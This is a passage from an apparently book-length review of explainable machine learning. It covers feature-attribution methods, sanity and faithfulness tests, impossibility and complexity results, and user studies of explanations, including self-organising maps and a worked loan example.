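A lender whose deep network is more accurate than any readable model can keep the network and add explanations afterwards. Most post-hoc methods score how much each feature contributed to a decision, but they calculate the scores differently and can produce conflicting explanations of the same decision.

### Five ways to score a feature

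A function with a single input is enough to show the differences:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays at 1. Suppose someone asks how much *x* contributed to the output at *x* = 2.

Gradient saliency gives each feature the slope of the output at the case itself:

score for feature *i* = ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

The function is flat at *x* = 2, so the score is zero. This is accurate for small changes, because moving *x* to 1.9 or 2.1 leaves the output at 1. But the score doesn't reflect *x*'s role in raising the output from 0 to 1.

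Integrated gradients compares the case **x** with a baseline **b**, such as an all-black image, and averages the slope along the straight line between them:

score for feature *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ between **b** and **x**

Along the line from a baseline of 0 to the case, the slope is 1 for half of the distance and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With this method, the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline.

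Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. It divides the relevance *R* of each unit among the unit's inputs, according to how much each input added to the unit's sum *z*:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ/*z*ⱼ)*R*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the value of input *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is its weight into unit *j*. At *x* = 2 the ReLU unit is off, so it passes no relevance back and *x* scores zero. The rule assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 in the formula. Variants of the rule treat positive and negative contributions differently.

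LIME fits a simple model *g*, usually a linear one, to the black box's behaviour around the case. It draws altered copies **z** of the case and minimises

Σ *π*(**z**)(*f*(**z**) − *g*(**z**))² + a penalty for complexity

where *π* gives more weight to copies near the original. The weights of *g* are the attributions. With equal weights and no penalty, copies spread evenly between 1 and 3 would give *x* a score of 0, while copies spread evenly between 0 and 4 would give it about 0.16.

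SHAP uses the Shapley values described earlier:

score for feature *i* = average over orders of *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)

*S* is the set of features that come before *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the case's values and the rest take values from a baseline. With a single feature and a baseline of 0, the score is again 1.

All of these results are calculated correctly. The gradient describes the effect of a small change in the input, while integrated gradients and SHAP divide the difference between the network's output and its baseline output among the inputs. The lender's two-unit network shows how much the baseline matters. The applicant has 0.50 for years in work, 0.80 for debt and 0.30 for savings, and a positive score means a loan.

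| Method | Baseline | Years in work | Debt | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | All zeros | +1.50 | −2.40 | +0.60 | −0.30 |
| SHAP | All zeros | +0.95 | −1.65 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | Successful applicant (0.50, 0.30, 0.40) | 0 | −1.23 | −0.17 | −1.40 |

LRP gives the same three scores as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The applicant's savings count in their favour when the baseline is someone with no savings, but against them when it is a successful applicant with more. A letter that gave the attributions without the baseline could therefore mislead the applicant about their savings.

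### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

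Nearly all the interviewees thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures, such as

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

For the lender's network, integrated gradients ranks debt and years in work as the top two features with the zero baseline, and debt and savings with the other baseline. Only debt appears in both pairs, so feature agreement is 50% even though the method is the same.

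The researchers compared six explanation methods on four data sets and found that they often disagreed, across several types of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement does not prove that any of the explanations is unfaithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer choosing how much. This would reduce confusion for users, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

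### Scrambling the network

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training cases, then compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks.

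Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at ReLU units, failed. When the researchers scrambled the weights, its maps hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. A clear outline of a bird in such a map is therefore poor evidence that the network recognised the bird by its outline.

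The result for integrated gradients was mixed. The method's defenders had already objected to an earlier version of the test, in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed out that integrated gradients gives a score of zero to every pixel that matches the baseline, whatever the network's weights. With a black baseline, this covers nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit. The earlier test also ignored the signs of the scores. Together, these choices produced a rank correlation of almost 1 between the scores from the trained and scrambled networks.

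When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Random gradients multiplied by the same image would give 0.42, so the trained network had little influence left. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect of the signs in their later paper, but the shape of the bird was still visible in the maps, so someone looking at them might not notice the change.

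Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a broader objection, that noise does well on the test. One common measure of similarity between two maps includes the factor

(2 × covariance + *C*) / (variance of map 1 + variance of map 2 + *C*)

where *C* is a small constant. Two maps of independent random dots have a covariance of zero, so the measure treats them as very different and the method that drew them passes. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the scrambled network ignores it too, and a faithful map should leave it blank both times.

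Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of the image in order of their scores and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the scrambling results.

Scrambling is still useful for exposing extreme cases. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gave random weights to the last three feed-forward layers of an image network and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps that a variant called SplitLRP produced before and after the change. Binder's argument explains why some similarity should remain, but a correlation this high means that the layers that choose the class barely affect the map, so the map can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another.

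### Removing the features that matter

Deletion tests remove features in order of importance and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. Removing a feature is difficult because a network needs some value for every feature, so researchers have to put something in its place.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this choice matters for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. They replaced patches of the scans with extreme black, extreme white or the image's darkest value, or hid them inside the network by masking its attention. The table gives the average area under the confidence curve for four of the methods. Lower values mean the method found patches that mattered more.

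| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with black, removing them in random order worked about as well as following any of the maps. The black value lay far outside the range of the scans, so the network probably lost confidence because the image looked strange, regardless of which patches were removed. Attention masking avoids this problem and shows clear differences between the methods.

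The same two methods lead in every column, and the replacement mainly affects how far ahead of chance they are. These figures support a narrower claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The test covered one network, which was correct on about 57% of 116 test scans. Low accuracy does not invalidate a test of faithfulness, but other networks might give different rankings.

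Even with a perfect way to remove features, researchers would have to decide what to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures:

- Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when only the features in the explanation remain. A small fall is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are missing. A large fall is better.
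- Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict the effect of many different changes. A low value is better.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of refusal to an applicant with high debt, a short work history and low savings. High debt alone would give 50%, and adding low savings would not change that. A short work history or low savings alone would give 10%, but the two together would give 80%. One explanation of the prediction names debt, while another names work history.

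| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 90 − 50 = 40 points | 90 − 80 = 10 points |
| Work history | 90 − 10 = 80 points | 90 − 50 = 40 points |

The explanation citing debt scores higher on sufficiency, while the one citing work history scores higher on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so researchers need to justify their choice of measure based on the setting.

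They apply this to American refusal notices, for which a US bank proposed choosing a fixed number of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. In their analysis, the form and purpose of the notice justify some parts of that procedure but leave others open. The same notice could therefore pass one reasonable test of faithfulness and fail another.

### Tasks with known answers

Researchers seldom know which pixels a network uses, but they can design tasks that are hard to solve without particular pixels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, drew rectangles or circles beside some handwritten digits. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both to 99% accuracy. A correct saliency map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. The maps produced by plain gradients and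 by guided backpropagation both did so.

In a harder version, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the photograph that determined the label, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation may have failed the original scrambling test partly because of the images. If a picture contains only one object, trained and untrained networks may both respond to it.

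Their results are encouraging but limited. They judged the maps by eye on example images. The network for paired photographs was only about 77% accurate, so it may not always have used the right one. A method that finds the relevant object in a simple task may also fail when a decision depends on several features together.

Localisation tests use ordinary photographs and check whether an explanation map falls on the labelled object. They assume that the network used the object rather than something else, such as the background. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger models do not reliably score better on these tests. A poor score could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly shows a network relying on the background.

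### Deceiving LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered cases, many of which look unlike real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. The developer trains a detector to recognise altered cases, then builds a model that discriminates against real people but follows a harmless rule whenever the detector identifies a case as altered. On data about criminal defendants, LIME and SHAP could attribute a classifier's decisions to innocuous features when it actually relied on race.

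The trick can be very simple. Suppose the lender rounds every value in its records to two decimal places. The copies that LIME draws at random will have values such as 0.5137, which distinguish them from real applicants. The model could refuse real applicants by postcode but judge the copies by debt, and LIME would then report debt as the reason.

*SHLIME: Foiling adversarial attacks fooling SHAP and LIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. Altered cases that look more like real ones should also be harder for the attack to detect. These attacks require a developer who intends to deceive, so they are not evidence that LIME and SHAP usually mislead honest users. They are a serious problem for outside auditors, however, because the model's developers may have something to hide.

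### What attributions cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. The limit holds even when developers are honest and the scores are calculated exactly. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

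Suppose two lenders each calculate a risk score from debt alone. Both scores are 0 with no debt and 0.5 for an applicant with a debt of 0.80. Lender A's score rises steadily with debt, while lender B's rises to 0.8 at a debt of 0.50 and then falls. With no debt as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute 0.5 of the score to debt for each lender. Yet reducing the applicant's debt slightly would lower the risk score with lender A and raise it with lender B.

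The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which a model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with debt. If the developer could have trained a sufficiently flexible model, then for any test based only on the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no test based on the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off. The proof uses two models that behave differently near the applicant but have the same attribution, as in the example.

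The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, and that the class of models is flexible enough to produce the required shapes. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and the usual methods give the right answer for linear models. The theorem needs no assumption about P and NP.

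The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks may seldom behave like lender B's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could identify which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients, LIME and an averaged form of gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

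The attributions are still useful for some purposes, since they correctly divide the output's difference from a baseline among the features. But an applicant who wants to know what to change would get a more direct answer from running the model on changed versions of the application. This can take many runs. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. The estimate assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change.

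The same problem arises with maps. With two prototypes, the margin between the squared distances is linear, so attributions describe it correctly. But suppose a map based on debt alone has "grant" nodes at 0 and 1 and a "refuse" node at 0.50. An applicant with a debt of 0.70 is refused by a margin of 0.05, while one with no debt gets a loan by a margin of 0.25. With the second applicant as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients attribute 0.30 towards refusal to the first applicant's debt. Yet cutting that debt to 0.60 would increase the margin for refusal to 0.15, so these attributions are not a safe guide to what the applicant should change, even though the model is readable.

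*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and a computer has checked the proof in the language Lean. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (placing every pair of features in order) at the same time. The two equally accurate networks described earlier illustrate why. One relies on debt and the other on savings, so a faithful ranking must differ between them, while a stable ranking must stay the same. Ranking the two features as tied would avoid the conflict, but a complete ranking does not allow ties.

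The theorem does not depend on the type of model, so it would apply to two equally good maps that relied on debt and savings in this way. It does not rule out reporting the two features as tied, or ranking them only for the model in use.

### How hard is it to find an exact explanation?

Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons avoid some of these problems because each has a precise meaning that a program can check. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard they are to compute for models with yes-or-no features. Barceló and colleagues later did the same for nearest-neighbour classifiers, in the work on sufficient reasons for prototypes described earlier. A computational problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

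| Question | Linear model, yes-or-no features | ReLU network, yes-or-no features | Nearest neighbour, yes-or-no features | Nearest neighbour, continuous features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | P | coNP-complete | P | P |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard | NP-hard |

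The last column uses ordinary straight-line distance, and both nearest-neighbour columns are for classifiers that consult only the single closest case.

Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is easy in a linear model because flipping each feature has a fixed effect on the score. A program flips the features in order of how far each one moves the score towards the other decision, largest first, until the decision changes. In a network, the effect of one flip depends on the others, so this method can fail.

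The entries marked P depend on no unproved assumption. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that may stay hard even for an algorithm that gets instant answers to any problem in NP. The claim that finding the network's smallest sufficient reason is strictly harder than an NP problem therefore needs a stronger assumption, that NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ.

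Even simple models can be hard to explain in some respects. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for a decision tree, though it is in P for a linear model. Counting how many possible applicants with certain values would get a loan is as hard for a linear model as for a deep network. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to explanations of whole models, again covering trees, linear models and networks.

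The nearest-neighbour results also apply to a labelled SOM, whose prototypes are the stored cases. If the map uses Manhattan distance and the applicant's change is also measured that way, finding the nearest counterfactual becomes NP-complete, even with one prototype per class. Artelt and Hammer avoided this difficulty because their model used ordinary distance, and they used Manhattan distance only to measure the change.

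Comparing the network's column with the last column would exaggerate the map's advantage, because the network's column assumes yes-or-no features and the last assumes continuous ones. With yes-or-no features, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete for both kinds of model. Nearest-neighbour models keep an advantage in checking sufficient reasons, but that result assumes the stored cases also have yes-or-no values, whereas SOM prototypes are averages and usually have values in between. A linear SVM belongs in the linear column. Neither paper covers an SVM with an RBF kernel.

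These classifications describe the hardest cases as problems grow, so a modern solver may still be able to handle a network with 34 features. They also measure work for a computer, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim in the 2020 paper that this is the right definition of interpretability.

### Would a map's explanations pass the same tests?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers report at least one scrambling test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability for their attributions. Ables and colleagues report no deletion or scrambling test for the closeness score, and TabSOM's agreement with other rankings does not replace such a test.

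An ordinary SOM receives its labels only after training, so shuffling the labels leaves every prototype where it was. The U-matrix, component planes, hit map and closeness scores would be exactly the same for a map with meaningless labels. These displays therefore fail the shuffled-label test completely. They still describe the applicants, whose data have not changed, but they don't explain why one of them was refused.

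The closeness score also fails a deletion test on the lender's two-node map, because it ranked years in work first although that feature had no effect on the decision. Comparing the two prototypes ranks debt first and so passes. This example uses only one invented applicant, and a proper test would need many real applicants and a realistic map.

A counterfactual is easier to test, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed application and see whether the decision changes. This works equally well for a deep network. For a self-organising map with continuous features and ordinary distance, however, a program can also establish in polynomial time that no smaller change would have been enough.

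## Do people understand models better with these explanations?

An explanation can match a model exactly and still mislead its reader, so researchers also need to test explanations on people. The results depend heavily on what the tests measure.

### What the experiments measure

Suppose a loan officer uses explanations to review the lender's decisions. As in DARPA's framework, researchers can ask the officer to predict the model's decisions, check how accurate the officer's own final decisions are, or ask how satisfying the explanations were. They can also include some wrong decisions and count how many the officer catches.

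Final accuracy is the most practical of these measures, but it can hide how an explanation affected people's decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise because people accept good advice more often or because they get better at telling good advice from bad. In this invented example, the model judges 80 of 100 applicants correctly.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct final decisions (of 100) |
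|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| Explanation A | 68 | 17 | 71 |
| Explanation B | 61 | 10 | 71 |

Explanation A makes the officer accept more advice, whether right or wrong, raising the acceptance rate from 75% to 85%. Explanation B mainly helps the officer reject wrong advice. If the model were right about only 40 applicants in 100 and the officer's habits stayed the same, A would lower the officer's accuracy from 45% to 43%, while B would raise it to about 60%. According to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations in most earlier experiments had effects like A's. They made people follow advice more but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

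### Simple models shown in full

A linear model with two features is about as transparent as a model can be. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether that transparency helps. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, while the rest saw only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same predictions for almost every flat, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

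If *m* is the model's prediction, the main measures were

simulation error = | *m* − participant's guess of *m* |

deviation = | *m* − participant's own estimate of the price |

People who saw the two weights predicted the model's output with the least error. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates for typical flats more accurate, because the model's were better on average. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but didn't rely on it any more.

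Transparency made some errors harder to catch. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this estimate less than people who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who saw the model's predictions. Both results held when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

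The likely cause is too much information. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices than the other groups with a model. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual flats, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

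The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = | final estimate − first estimate | / | *m* − first estimate |

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first guess towards a model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature black box.

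If eight weights can distract people, the 300 numbers in a 10 × 10 map of loan applicants could easily distract them too. However, maps show their numbers as pictures, which people may find easier to take in than a list of weights.

### Reading a self-organising map

In *Evaluating the Quality of Use of Visual Data-Mining Tools*, Marghescu, Rajanen and Back (2004) taught 26 students to use three SOM programs. The students trained maps on companies' financial data, answered five questions about the companies and then filled in a questionnaire. In the questionnaire, 24 students (92%) agreed that the maps showed clusters well, but only 16 (62%) had given acceptable or good answers about how many clusters there were and what characterised them. At least eight students therefore thought the maps showed clusters well but had given a poor answer about them.

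Some students may have read a bad map correctly, so the display may not have been the main problem. They trained their own maps and found it hard to get a suitable one. Only half found the SOM's settings easy to understand, and 27% were satisfied with the time it took to get a good map. Nearly three quarters had no experience of data analysis. The study had no group using another display, so it is unclear whether 62% is a good result for this task. The students did much better when they compared particular companies by their positions on the map.

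*Evaluating Multidimensional Visualization Techniques in Data Mining Tasks* (Marghescu, 2008) compared a SOM with eight other visualisation techniques. Three groups of students looked at ready-made pictures of the same kind of financial data and tried seven tasks with each picture, such as finding outliers, describing a cluster and comparing companies. The table counts the tasks on which at least half of a group answered correctly. A survey plot draws each value as a bar, and principal components analysis (PCA) plots the companies on the plane in which they vary most.

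| Display | 12 students who had used SOMs and the data | 13 students who knew them only in theory | 27 students new to the data, most also new to SOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All SOM views together | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| SOM component planes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| SOM U-matrix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SOM with clusters drawn by software | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Survey plot | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| PCA plot | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The combined SOM views were the best display in the study for experienced students, but newcomers using them scored below half on every task. This weakens the claim that maps are innately explainable, because a rejected loan applicant is much more like the newcomers. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience, because the experienced students also knew the data and had practised with SOMs rather than the other displays. Every student also saw the SOM pictures last, after plenty of practice on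 the same questions.

The marking was also generous. Students reported from one to 18 clusters on one SOM view, and Marghescu counted all the answers as correct because the question was only whether they could identify any clusters. Answers for the U-matrix ranged from one to six. Most students agreed on four clusters only when software had already drawn the borders.

Both studies tested how well students could explore data. The students did not have to predict a classifier's decisions or catch its mistakes, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about maps as explanations.

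### Do people see the same resemblance as the model?

An explanation by prototype works only if the reader can see why the model treats two cases as similar. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with image classifiers in 19 studies with 950 participants. Two of the methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of a photograph with stored patches from training photographs. The other two, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps.

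In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for photographs of birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked from four, when the model was right |
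|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The gap between the first two columns shows how well an explanation helped them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The gap was largest for ProtoPNet, at 19.6 points, and smallest for ProtoTree, at 3.2 points, so prototypes do not by themselves make a model's errors easy to spot. When people chose among four classes, Grad-CAM did best, but only when the network was right. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM picked the correct class 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

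Participants also rated how similar the matched image parts looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, but neither was statistically significant. People could therefore look at a prototype and the matching part of a photograph without seeing what the model had matched.

Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about decision trees alone does not explain their poor results with ProtoTree. Those results also came from an easier task than a real user would face. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions.

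A SOM trained on loan records might do better, because it measures similarity in features that people can read, such as debt and savings. But people may weigh those features differently from the map. A loan officer might consider two applicants alike because both have high debt, while the map separates them because their savings differ. HIVE tested only images, so it does not show how common such mismatches would be.

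### Preferences and performance

People often like prototype explanations. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and showed them four types of explanation. Fourteen liked prototypes best. They liked seeing boxes around particular parts of a bird, because birdwatchers explain identifications to each other in the same way. Opinions on heatmaps were divided, and many users complained that the heatmaps just highlighted the whole bird.

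The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed the explanations themselves and told the users so. The users' preference therefore shows which explanations seemed plausible and useful, but they had no faithful explanation to compare them with. Two users with some knowledge of AI asked how closely such explanations would match the app's actual method. Another worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners something false, the danger Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

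Participants in HIVE were also more confident of their understanding than their results justified. They rated it at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They still valued the explanations. To choose a model without them, participants wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate on average for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. By that standard, many would have chosen the best deep network for intrusion detection over the plain SOM, which scored 20.2 points lower on one benchmark.

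One experiment with prototypes had slightly better results. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *CoProNN*, asked people to identify wild bees with the help of a deep network. Everyone saw the network's suggestion, and one group also saw which traits, such as "fuzzy orange", the photograph shared with computer-generated pictures of those traits. Each person classified ten photographs, and the network's suggestion was wrong for two.

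| | Suggestion only (41 people) | Suggestion and explanation (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number correct out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.24 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 29.3% | 23.5% |

The data are too weak to support Chiaburu and colleagues' firm conclusion that the explanations improved performance. The average scores differed by 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.34 based on the reported spread of scores, so chance could easily account for the difference. Chance could also easily account for the difference in wrong suggestions. A trial would need nearly a thousand people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement as small as 0.19. In the accompanying survey, about 62% of those who saw the explanations said that these had helped them understand causes, a much more favourable result than their scores.

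### Newer trials of attributions

Shapley values have become the standard way to score features, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested how much they help people in high-stakes work. Across 3,735 interactions between people and AI, the explanations did not improve analysts' performance but consistently raised their confidence. This is worse than no effect, because an analyst who is more confident but no more accurate has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

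The trial also compared explanations' scores on computer benchmarks with their usefulness to people. HIVE had found a mismatch between the two for Grad-CAM. How precisely a heatmap picked out the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction.

The model's prediction may be the most useful part of its advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual reasoning problems with an AI's answer and, in some conditions, a written explanation, highlighted image areas or the model's probabilities for each option. The answer brought most of the gain in accuracy. Probabilities had the highest average accuracy and the best rate of recovery from errors, but the added formats did not differ significantly, so this is only a hint. It would be easy to test on a labelled self-organising map, because each node's mix of past defaulters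 and repayers gives a rough probability.

Reviews of trust do not establish whether explanations help people understand models. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) covers 90 studies, of which 25 used deep networks and 15 used SVMs. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. A questionnaire can show that people trust an SVM more after an explanation, but not whether that trust is warranted or whether they can predict what the SVM will do.

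### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Researchers can separate the two by asking for a decision before and after the advice. If the officer was wrong at first and the model is right, the officer should switch. If the officer was right and the model is wrong, the officer should stand firm. Two rates follow:

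relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the person was right and the model wrong

Good explanations should raise both AI reliance (following the system when it is right) and self-reliance (keeping one's own correct answer when the system is wrong). *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested explanation interfaces, including a chat assistant, and found that people who trusted the system more had higher AI reliance but lower self-reliance. The interfaces made people feel that they understood the system better and made them trust it more, which partly explains why they also relied on it too much. People who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered performed better with the system. These are correlations, so more capable participants may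 have done well on both the test and the task. They still suggest that researchers should test people's understanding instead of asking them to rate it.

People do not always over-rely on AI advice. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court claims against defendants who had not responded met the legal requirements. Those with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and its good advice helped more than its bad advice hurt. They generally did better than either the assistant alone or people working without it. However, the experiment did not test whether explanations made the difference.

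Under-reliance may be more common than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that reached this conclusion across many kinds of AI system. It also cites a 2021 study of over-reliance, in which doctors changed correct diagnoses of medical images to match wrong AI advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observed both problems in the same people, who departed from the model's predictions on typical flats, where it was better than they were, and followed them too closely on unusual ones.

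Some remedies work by making people think before they agree. Asking for a first estimate seems to have helped in the flat-price experiments. Other researchers have used "cognitive forcing", which puts an obstacle, such as a delay, in the way of accepting advice. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort, so a loan officer with hundreds of applications to review might soon look for ways around it.

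Of the remedies, a SOM could most naturally supply the note about unusual flats. The distance limit suggested earlier for unfamiliar loan applicants would probably flag the flat with three bathrooms. Flagging unusual cases is a different use of the map from explaining its classifications, and it could work alongside any classifier.

### A trial of maps against LIME and SHAP

None of these experiments compares SOM displays with LIME or SHAP on the same task. Comparing results across experiments would not answer the question either, because the students were looking for clusters in financial data while the analysts were checking predictions.

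A fair trial would start with one labelled map as the classifier for everyone. LIME and SHAP can explain any model, including a map, so all participants could see the same decisions about the same loan applicants and differ only in the explanation. The researchers would assign people at random to one of these groups:

| Group | What participants see besides the decision | What the comparison tests |
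|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Nothing | Whether any explanation helps |
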